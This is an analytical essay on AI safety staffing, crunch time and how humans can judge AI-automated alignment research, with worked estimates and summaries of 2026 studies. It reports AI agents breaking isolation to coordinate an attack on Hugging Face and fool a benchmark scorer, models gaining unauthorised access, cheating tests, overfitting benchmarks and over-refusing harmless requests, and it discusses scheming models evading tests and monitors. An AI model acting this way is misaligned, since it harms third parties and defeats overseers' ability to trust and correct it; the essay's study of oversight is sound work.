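| Researchers available | Researcher-years in six months | Increase from 100 more people |
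|---|---|---|
| 604, as counted | 302 | 17% |
| 906, if the count is 50% too low | 453 | 11% |
| 1,208, if the count is 100% too low | 604 | 8% |
| 90, at four large AI companies | 45 | 111% |

The last row matters most if the work really requires access to the dangerous model. A hundred more people spread across the field would raise its output modestly, but inside the companies they would more than double the number able to work on that model directly. The company figures are shaky, since one commenter put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40, and the count leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time. Even if the true company figures were twice as high, a hundred more people would still be an increase of more than half. Organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 people in the count, and METR, with 31, also get some access to unreleased models, so the number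 of people with access lies somewhere between the rows.

The calculation assumes that newcomers are as productive as experienced researchers and need no supervision. Let n be the number of newcomers, p the output of each as a fraction of an experienced researcher's, s the share of an experienced researcher's time that each one takes up, and t the length of crunch time in years. Then

```
net gain in researcher-years = n × (p − s) × t
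```

With p = 1 and s = 0, a hundred people add 50 researcher-years in six months, as before. If each works at half the rate of an experienced researcher and takes up a fifth of an experienced researcher's time, they add 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 15. If each works at a fifth of the rate and takes up three tenths of the time, they add 100 × (−0.1) × 0.5 = −5, and the field would do better without them. These values are invented, but they show that the net contribution can be negative. Beginners take more research time than they add at first, so it is best to train them before crunch time, while an experienced researcher's hour is worth less.

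The field has many beginners but few senior researchers who can supervise them. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of sources gathered in late April 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year, several times the number of people who worked on technical safety in 2025. Employers respond to the shortage of supervisors by hiring only people who can contribute without much guidance, and research managers seem especially scarce. Most of these fellows will therefore not become crunch-time researchers unless they get the later, slower part of their training. If there is no safe window, a programme that turns fifty promising juniors into people who can work alone may be worth more than one that recruits five hundred new juniors.

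### Whether a few hundred people can matter

An extra 50 researcher-years can seem negligible against a deadline set by some of the richest companies in the world. The 2025 count's compiler compared AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers over 13 years, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 2,000. These numbers came from ChatGPT with a web search, so they are rough, but they suggest that hard technical projects with a clear goal have needed several times as many people as AI safety now has. The compiler found them encouraging because a few thousand focused people seemed to be enough.

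A commenter estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities grows by 30% to 40% a year. If it grows by 35% a year and the number of safety researchers grows by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers falls by more than a quarter in three years. AI agents may widen the gap further if, as seems likely, they speed up capabilities research first.

The usual reply is that the two groups have different tasks. Capabilities researchers have to build a system, whereas safety researchers may only have to recognise that it is dangerous, find out why, and persuade the company to stop or to change one part of the training. A few correct judgments could decide the outcome. Anthropic lost three days of training when it returned to an earlier copy of Mythos Preview, a decision that depended on people understanding what a few strange comments meant.

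I find this reply half right as an argument for training, because it cuts both ways.

If the outcome depends on a handful of judgments, a handful of excellent judges might be enough, and the hundredth trainee would add very little. More people help if the judgments have to be made in many places at once. Several companies may reach dangerous capabilities within months of each other, each with several models in training, and outsiders may need to check what each company claims. But a correct judgment changes nothing unless someone with authority accepts it, and a few hundred people with no standing in the companies would not have their judgments accepted, however well they reasoned.

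### Two emergencies in 2026

An incident in July 2026 was a small test of what a safety emergency requires. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

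*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that three outsiders carried out at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They began on the day they reached an agreement with OpenAI and published four weeks later, on 26 August. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

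Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had under seven minutes per transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. So the investigators handed most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them, but they judged that the investigation would have been impossible in the time without it. People in the no-window case would be in much the same position, relying on a fast assistant whose work they could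 not trust.

Their most telling work was checking whether their data was complete. During the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. Most of the relevant activity was evidently missing. A larger check by OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of it, and a less sceptical team could have written a confident report based on that fraction. OpenAI invited them back to study a much fuller collection. They ran the same kind of test on the new data and concluded that it covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

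OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, could redact non-public information, and kept the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned fixes out of scope. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. Some readers wanted outsiders to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as air-crash investigators.

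The other emergency response began in early April, before the July incidents, when Anthropic started a company-wide effort to harden its defences because its models had become worth stealing and its staff were using autonomous agents on a large scale. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, moved some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

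Anthropic could do this quickly because much of the work had clear criteria for success. A computing cluster either blocks outgoing traffic by default or it doesn't, and an engineer who already knows the company's systems can make the change and test it. By contrast, nobody could give Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt criteria for a finished investigation, so they had to decide which questions the evidence could answer, be suspicious of the dataset, and recognise a misleading summary from an AI assistant. They also needed enough of a reputation for OpenAI to let them in and for outsiders to believe them. A company can reassign engineers in a week, but investigators need to have this kind of judgment already.

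The contrast is imperfect, because Anthropic's response also faced fuzzy questions and did worse on them. Its monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer. And while the teams were meeting the plan's criteria, the company was paying too little attention to tests run by outside partners, which the plan didn't cover. In those tests, its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

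Three people managed the OpenAI investigation, which supports the view that small numbers can matter. But they were among the most experienced people in the field, and nobody ran the same investigation with newcomers for comparison. By the end of August Anthropic was also planning to bring in METR for an independent review of its own incidents. Two companies were therefore calling on the same small organisation within weeks of each other, over incidents that fell far short of a catastrophe.

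### What a slowdown would buy

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and spoke of an extra year or two. Extra time has several uses. *Slowing AI* lists technical safety research, research on strategy and governance, action by governments, and paying the cost of making a critical model safe once it exists. For technical research, the value of extra time depends on how many people are there to use it, as simple multiplication shows:

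```
600 people × 0.5 years =   300 researcher-years
700 people × 0.5 years =   350
600 people × 1.5 years =   900
700 people × 1.5 years = 1,050
```

An extra year adds 600 researcher-years to a field of 600 people and 700 to a field of 700. A hundred more trained people add 50 researcher-years in a six-month crunch and 150 in an 18-month one. Time and trained people make each other more valuable, so someone who expects a slowdown has more reason to train people, provided those people will be ready to use the extra time.

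A slowdown also means that training that would otherwise finish too late can still be useful. In the earlier no-window timeline, someone who starts in January 2027 with a three-year training lag is ready a year after the danger date. If a slowdown delays that date by two years, she has a year to work. But companies that waited for the slowdown before training anyone would use up much of the extra time on training.

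Two pauses at Anthropic showed the same effect on a small scale. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system and tested the tasks, flagging more than 10% of them for problems. The pause was useful because people who understood the tasks were available to examine them. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training for several weeks, and some of it was still awaiting manual review at the end of August. More qualified reviewers would have shortened that wait. Trained people therefore make a pause more useful and shorten the delay it causes, which may make a company more willing to pause.

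Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety ahead of speed from a slowdown across the whole field, which would need industry and government to coordinate in a way that others can verify. Verification would take skilled people, since somebody has to read a rival's training records and tell whether it has slowed down. If the same few dozen experts had to police the agreement and do the research it was meant to make time for, they would spend much of the extra time on policing.

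## The role of trained people when AI does the research

In the long-window case, AI systems do most of the alignment research and people decide what to believe and act on. Training those people is worthwhile only if it makes them better judges than sensible outsiders with good tools. That depends on what evidence the judges have and where human judgment tends to fail.

### Judging the work and judging its maker

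In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation of research. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow its claims, which is output-focused, or ask about the reputation of the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it, which is process-focused. Most judgments use both. For example, a detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but also because few people could make up so much detail. The second reason would fail if Bob were superintelligent, and the alibi would then be almost no evidence.

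Researchers probably rely on evidence about how work was produced more than they notice. When they read a colleague's paper, they assume the colleague was trying to find the right answer. They have less reason to assume this of an AI agent, whose training may have rewarded reports that merely looked right, so they have to judge more from the work itself, which takes knowledge of the subject.

Studying the AI instead of its papers still takes expertise. Suppose people can check an AI's answers to easy and moderately hard physics problems but not to very hard ones. They can train it on the easy problems, test it on the moderate ones, and use the result to guess how it will do on the very hard ones. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception. Both methods are alignment research, and somebody has to interpret the results. A scheming model could also behave well whenever it suspected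 a test, which would make its behaviour unreliable evidence.

### Why empirical research is easier to judge

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In some fields, they check whether a number improves, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data. These questions are less clear-cut, but people keep correcting their answers through new experiments and mathematical proof. In conceptual research, people can't rely on experiments or proof and can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debate, where disagreements tend to persist.

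This division doesn't depend on how much insight the work took. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions that physicists could test, so for this purpose it counts as normal science. In alignment, an experiment on whether a model hides its intentions is empirical work, while planning how to align systems that don't exist yet and trying to define what makes something an agent are conceptual work.

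Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating the empirical work because people have a good record of judging similar science. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can examine every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Companies that want AI to find cures for cancer will also have to learn to judge the AI's research, and alignment researchers can use what they learn. He expects automated empirical research to help people judge conceptual research later. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

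*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures, all of which public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

One critic of Carlsmith's essay thinks that even normal science depends on judgment that is hard to check. The critic had found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they release, about ten milliseconds and about one millisecond. Repeating the experiments would confirm both. The critic thought that one experiment rested on a false assumption and hadn't measured reabsorption at all, which more careful measurement wouldn't reveal. Carlsmith replied that once someone suspects this, an experiment can probably test it. The critic answered that this helps only with the problems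 an AI reports. People can usually confirm a gap that an AI points out in a study, but if it reports that the study is sound, they can't confirm that nothing is missing.

In a long window, much of a reviewer's job will be looking for problems that reports leave out, because the most worrying reports will be those that mention no problem. Two of the people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also saw judgment as the bottleneck. They thought AI could easily produce many ideas, and that the challenge was telling the good ones from the bad.

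Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that the argument for trusting such an AI would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. The most important decision, whether to trust the AI, therefore depends on conceptual judgment, the type for which people have the weakest record.

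### How honest research could produce a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute start from that final estimate. They picture a series of AI agents in which Agent 1 and human researchers study Agent 2 before anyone relies on it, and produce an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that Agent 2 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, Agent 2 joins the research and helps to assess Agent 3. One mistaken assessment can therefore undermine all the later ones.

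Bowkis and colleagues worry that the assessment could be confident but wrong, even without sabotage. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent could already be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, though in that case people would at least know the plan had failed.

One argument starts with fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what honesty tests imply about behaviour outside the tests, or which lines of research deserve more effort. Human judgment on such tasks can be wrong in a consistent direction. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley failed to detect it in 1887 and Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

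Physics recovered because later work exposed the mistake. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, a mistake might not come to light until a misaligned model is released, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents must do these tasks reliably the first time.

The problem of overlapping evidence is easy to show with invented numbers. Suppose that, before any tests, people think Agent 2 is as likely to be scheming as not. Agent 1 then runs ten studies, and Agent 2 passes them all. A model that wasn't scheming would always pass, while a scheming one would have a one-in-three chance of passing each study. If the studies are independent, the chance that a scheming model would pass all ten is

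```
(1/3)^10 = 1/59,049
```

and the probability that Agent 2 is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.002%. Now suppose that all ten studies assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and in that case a scheming model would pass every study. Then

```
chance that a scheming model passes all ten = 0.9 × 1/59,049 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1
probability that Agent 2 is scheming        = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1)           ≈ 9%
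```

The risk is now several thousand times higher, even though every study was carried out correctly. Ten more studies based on the same theory would leave the risk at 9%.

The 10% doesn't appear in any of the ten reports. It has to come from someone who knows the field well enough to notice the shared theory and doubt it, as a trained judge could. Real connections may be much harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are linked.

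### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Human researchers also make these mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect them to be harder to find in research done by AI.

Training on human feedback puts optimisation pressure on AI models to produce research that people approve of. This tends to remove the errors people notice and leave the ones they miss, so the errors that reach a reviewer are likely to be ones that reviewers overlook.

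AI agents also make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues. An agent could therefore leave details in a test that no human reviewer would check but that reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Research done by AI is also more uniform than research done by people, because copies of one model share the same training, while human researchers have had different teachers and made different mistakes. If one copy misreads a certain kind of result, the others probably will too, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

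The fourth reason is volume. An assessment based on AI research may draw on far more studies than one based on human research, with more hidden connections between them, and reviewers will be under pressure to read quickly. The fifth is that the argument for a superintelligent AI's safety might use concepts people cannot follow, in which case no reviewer could find an error in it.

Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, so current models do produce work that only looks successful. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they claim this will become harder as AI takes on work that is more difficult to check.

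### What people would do early and late

In the early stage of automation, people make most of the judgments that the assessment depends on. They decide whether a result would hold outside the experiment, whether a model has really improved or has only learned to score well, whether the tests cover enough situations, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Even work that seems routine requires judgment. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report. Someone who reads only the final report accepts these choices without seeing them.

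In the late stage, agents write the assessments and gradually start using concepts in them that are unfamiliar to people. They also invent their own measures of success. A flawed measure would affect all the research that used it, so an hour spent checking a measure is probably worth more than an hour spent checking any one result.

### Whether expertise is enough

Bowkis and colleagues give a strong reason to train expert judges. If the most important tasks are so hard to judge, the people judging them should be as good as possible. But their work also gives a strong reason to doubt that experts will be enough, because human judgment is systematically flawed on these tasks and experts can share the flaws, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. Bowkis and colleagues list selecting and training judges among the ways to improve supervision, along with better interfaces and structured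 methods of pooling expert opinion, but they think such measures will probably be insufficient.

Both conclusions can be true because some tasks are hard only for people without the relevant training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running experiments on tasks that specialists can supervise easily and non-specialists can't. Training should make a large difference on these tasks. On other tasks, specialists also make mistakes, and training might only make them more confident. An overall safety assessment probably includes both kinds of task. In the ten-study example, a specialist could learn to notice that the studies share a theory. But even the best specialist might be unable to tell whether the theory has a 2%, 10% or 40% chance of being wrong, which would put the risk that Agent 2 is scheming at about 2%, 9% or 29% respectively.

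Even good reviewers can share a bias. If ten of them learned the field from the same few mentors, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A company that wants independent opinions therefore needs enough reviewers with different backgrounds.

It may also be hard to tell who has good judgment. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay observed that in ordinary science, people with good judgment often see the answer early and then collect enough evidence to convince everyone else. When the evidence never becomes decisive, bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can gain influence and hire others who agree. A training programme in conceptual alignment research runs the same risk, because nobody can easily check its teachers' judgment.

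Colleagues at the same Institute have described the limits of human supervision more broadly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, identify five bottlenecks:

- biased judgment that changes with context
- values that differ and conflict
- limited attention
- a limited ability to reason about what would have happened in other circumstances
- difficulty verifying work beyond one's own expertise

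Training alignment researchers helps most directly with the last of these. It may also reduce some biases and improve people's reasoning about how a model would behave in untested situations. It increases total attention only by adding people, and it can't settle whose values an AI should follow. Voudouris and colleagues expect the cognitive and social sciences to play a major part in easing these bottlenecks, so technical training in alignment is only part of what better supervision requires.

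### Whether experiments could replace the judges

A company might hope to avoid these difficulties by letting AI invent ways of training safe models and checking each one by experiment. *Automation collapse*, a post linked to the same Institute, explains why this would still leave the work of assuring safety to people. It compares three arrangements:

1. People design a training method that they have reason to think is safe, and AI fills in the details.
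2. AI designs the method, and people run safety tests on the models it produces.
3. AI designs the method, and people also read and judge its reasoning about why the method is safe.

According to the post, testing alone is a version of the first arrangement. Test results are reassuring only if people have good reason to believe the tests would catch an unsafe model. That reason has to cover the whole system, including the AI that does the designing, the resources it can use and the tests themselves. If people can supply it, they have in effect designed a safe method and left AI to fill in the details. This may still make research much faster, but people should write the argument for safety before the automated research starts, and it needs as much scrutiny as any other human argument.

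Suppose the tests are honeypots, staged situations meant to tempt a model to misbehave. If the model never misbehaves, it may be safe, or the AI that built the honeypots may have failed to build a tempting one. More honeypots from the same AI won't show which is true unless someone can argue that that AI is capable of building good ones and is trying to.

Reading the AI's reasoning avoids this collapse, but it requires people who can judge that reasoning. For example, an AI might search through hundreds of paraphrases of a harmless request until one makes a mostly well-behaved model do something bad. This would look like evidence of misalignment. Reviewers would need to know how the AI found the example and how unlikely it is in ordinary use to see that it proves little about the model's intentions. A reader added that people would also need reason to trust their own approval of such arguments,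 especially arguments unlike any they have seen.

The post leaves out the possibility that people trust the AI to know when it is right and stop checking, which is close to the full-replacement case. In the other cases, people have to assure safety, but the number needed varies greatly. A few experts might write one safety argument covering a system that runs thousands of agents, whereas reading the agents' reasoning takes more people as the agents produce more of it.

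### How much each reviewer would have to check

According to a rough estimate from 2023, AI could do as much alignment research each month as 15,000 people could do in 15 months, or 225,000 researcher-months. The estimate assumes that a developer trains a model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, then stops developing more capable models and uses the same computing power to run copies of this one on alignment research. The copies would produce about 20 million tokens a second, and 100 tokens are assumed to be worth one second of a human researcher's work. The figure of 100 tokens is more or less a guess, and the estimate's assumptions seem to imply about three times as much research, because one step of the calculation allows for AI working around the clock and another does not.

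Even the lower figure is far more than people could check. The table divides it among different numbers of reviewers, each spending 160 hours a month only on review. The figure of 604 reviewers comes from the 2025 count of technical safety researchers, and the figure of 90 comes from that count's numbers for four large AI companies.

| Reviewers | Researcher-months for each to check per month | Time for each researcher-month |
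|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,500 | 4 minutes |
| 190 | 1,184 | 8 minutes |
| 604 | 373 | 26 minutes |
| 704 | 320 | 30 minutes |

Nobody can check a month of research in half an hour, and a hundred more reviewers would hardly help. In the 2023 scenario, 604 reviewers would have about ten seconds to check each hour of agent work. The problem is less extreme today. At Anthropic, interactive agents worked six hours in August for every hour that employees worked, so staff who did nothing but review would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

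People therefore could not read everything, and would have to rely on samples. Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 studies, of which 100 share a serious flaw, and reviewers check a random 200, or 2%. If a reviewer who reads a flawed study recognises the flaw half the time, each flawed study has a 1% chance of exposing the problem. The chance that at least one of them does is

```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%
```

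If reviewers recognise the flaw only 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Doubling the number of reviewers raises it to about 18%. In this example, training the original reviewers to recognise the flaw half the time helps much more than doubling their number. If no reviewer would recognise the flaw, the chance is zero however many there are.

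Because AI research is uniform, finding a flaw in one study can lead people to the same flaw in many others, whereas unrelated flaws would have to be found separately. Carlsmith also notes that research can continue while reviewers evaluate it, with reviewers stepping in only when they find a problem. This saves time, but faulty results can pile up before reviewers catch them, and later research may already depend on them.

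### AI help for the judges

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help the reviewers as well as the researchers. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which has the better case. In decomposition, people and AI break a hard question into smaller ones that are easier to check. Developers can also train an AI to imitate human judgments and make far more of them than people could.

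If these methods worked well, they would reduce the need for expertise, because a person who couldn't find the mistake in a study might still recognise it when an AI debater pointed it out. Carlsmith doubts they would do this for the hardest work. He thinks a huge team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI divided the task into small pieces and debated the relevant points for them. A trained reviewer could end up in a similar position, as in the example given with the 2023 estimate, where AIs doing research write huge programs in languages they have invented, and a person tries to decide which of two AI debaters is right about whether one line creates a security hole.

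Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions would still require difficult judgments, such as how much an experiment on one specially built model reveals about whether another model is scheming, and that experts might disagree. They add that existing methods have no good way to recombine answers that depend on one another. In the ten-study example, separate debates about each study's methods could conclude that all ten are sound and still miss the risk that the studies share.

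AI assistance can also make the AI's errors harder for people to notice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that on safety-related questions an AI got wrong, groups of crowd workers were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with one kind of AI assistance. The raters weren't trained researchers, and the comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused the drop. But the result shows why good assistance would have to make errors easier to notice, instead of just giving people an answer to accept.

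In the short term, scalable oversight probably increases the need for experts, because developing it requires them. To test whether a method helps non-specialists, researchers need tasks for which a specialist can supply the right answer. They also need people who can plant realistic errors in a collection of research and see which ones reviewers miss, a test that Bowkis and colleagues recommend. If the methods succeed, a few experts could cover much more work by concentrating on the questions that still need judgment after AI has divided up the rest.

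Bowkis and colleagues also propose a way to give reviewers less to read. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies, chosen so that another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. Fewer studies would mean fewer hidden connections. But accurate predictions would show only that the new studies preserved the original conclusions, so people would still have to judge whether those conclusions were right.

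### Institutions that can use the judgments

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural and that progress depends on institutional capacity. If so, more capable AI would not be enough to speed up the research. The estimate of 225,000 researcher-months does not account for this, since it converts computing power into alignment research at a fixed rate.

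Capacity is weak in peer review, for example. *An alignment journal coming soon* describes peer review in alignment as fragmented and undersupplied. Reviewers have little incentive, some kinds of alignment research have no suitable pool of reviewers, and existing journals and conferences move too slowly. Online forums are faster but generally don't certify quality. An AI agent might therefore finish a study long before any competent outsider examined it, and a more capable agent would lengthen the queue of unreviewed work.

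The structural argument is most convincing for fuzzy work. An AI agent can check much of its crisp work by running the code, without an institution's approval. An overall safety assessment has no such check, so the people with authority need some other basis for accepting it. Trained reviewers can supply only part of the missing capacity. A company also has to decide what evidence it will require, who will check it and who can stop a release if the evidence falls short. It could make these decisions before a safe window opens and test them on the AI-written research that its staff already have to review.

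## What experiments show about how much trained people add

Several experiments from 2026 give evidence on how much trained people add to what AI can do, although none was designed to measure the value of training. How much people add depends heavily on the task, and they did worst at proposing methods.

### Proposing methods

Weak-to-strong supervision imitates, on a small scale, the problem of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak AI model stands in for the people and a stronger one for the capable AI. The strong model learns a task from the weak one's answers, mistakes included, and researchers then measure whether it has overtaken its teacher. In the study behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which appeared in April, the student model was about eight times as large as the teacher. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered,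 or PGR:

```
PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)
```

Suppose the teacher scores 60% on a test, and the student would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 64.6% after learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. Each agent could run its own experiments, read the others' findings on a shared forum and send a method to a server that returned its PGR. The agents worked about 800 hours in total, at a cost of roughly $18,000. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, so the agents had around seven times as long.

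The agents' methods did less well in new settings. Their best method, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tried only one method there and scored it in a simple way, so the trial doesn't prove that such methods fail at scale. But Anthropic warns that the agents tend to exploit features peculiar to the models and data they work with.

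The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight given to different training examples. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their PGR was a little under three times the human result instead of more than four times. They made much less progress when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

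*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) expanded from a single score to ten alignment failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about half an hour.

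Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results as a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 60%, 50% and 0% of the gaps scores zero, although the ordinary average is 37%. The agents' best scores ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

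For comparison, the researchers bought 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea, and a second expert reviewed it. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the people. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while leaving the model's general abilities sufficiently intact.

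The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people never saw a result, so they could not correct a method that helped on two benchmarks but failed on the third. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose that 150 methods all truly closed 30% of the gap and chance moved each score by about five points. The highest score would typically be about 43%, while an equally good human idea that the researchers trained three times would probably score close to 30%. A fairer comparison would give people the same easy access to feedback as the agents. The April study came closer to this.

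These advantages can't explain all of the agents' lead, because in April the people could test and revise their methods and still lost by a wide margin. Cost also favours the agents. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour, and produced a single untested idea. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, at $4 an hour each, plus the computing needed for training, and produced around 150 tested methods for one failure.

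The best human idea and the best AI method against deception were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agent also paired false statements with true ones in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model would learn to correct false claims without contradicting everything. The human proposal instead concentrated training on the prompts where the model gave in to pressure. In this case, years of experience and a literature search led to much the same core idea.

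Chen and colleagues then tested whether people could help by setting the direction. They started 30 new runs from the 30 human ideas, letting the agents abandon an idea after a fair trial, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups performed about equally well. In a further experiment on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas widened the search at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

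Human research still contributed to these results. Every run, guided or not, began with AI agents compiling a survey of published methods, most of which people had presumably invented. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. Removing the survey from a sycophancy run lowered the best score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though there was only one run of each kind, so the drop could be partly chance. The guided runs tested how much one more idea from one more researcher helped agents that had already read the field's past work.

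The August study also used a model closer to those that companies release. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is a more encouraging sign of practical use than the April trial. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

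All of these results concern crisp tasks, where the agents knew what score to raise and could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had raised it. On such tasks, a newcomer who has learned to propose training methods will probably add little that cheap agents can't supply. The comparison group also had only a few years' experience, and Chen and colleagues say that researchers at the leading companies might do better with more time and resources.

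### Choosing what to measure

In both contests, people had chosen the scores that the agents were trying to raise. Chen and colleagues show how much that choice matters. They set one team of agents to work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model processes. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse by 11.9% on a third, so the agents had learned to beat one test without fixing the model's weakness to prompt injection.

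Three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different jailbreak benchmark, had similar results. The teams improved their own scores, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero. On two of the three benchmarks, the highest-scoring methods tended to make the model refuse harmless requests too, and one model answered only 6% of them. The researchers caught this because they had thought to check how many harmless prompts the models answered and had set a minimum of 58%.

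They also checked, fairly loosely, that the methods left the models' general abilities intact. Instruction following got worse on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These drops passed the check because, with only 200 test questions, it could not distinguish drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points from chance. Someone has to decide whether a more honest model that follows instructions less well is an improvement, and how large a test is needed to tell. Here, people had already made those decisions, and the agents worked within them.

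These experiments show that a poor choice of measure can make a large amount of research worthless. They don't show that it takes an experienced researcher to choose well, since nobody asked newcomers or AI agents to choose the benchmarks for comparison. The nearest comparison comes from outside alignment. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares three AI judges of how well a text uses its sources. Experts guided the criteria for one, and AI coding agents wrote the criteria for the other two from a short description. The expert-guided judge agreed better with the experts' consensus, but its correlation with their overall scores was only 0.37, and the paper calls the comparison preliminary.

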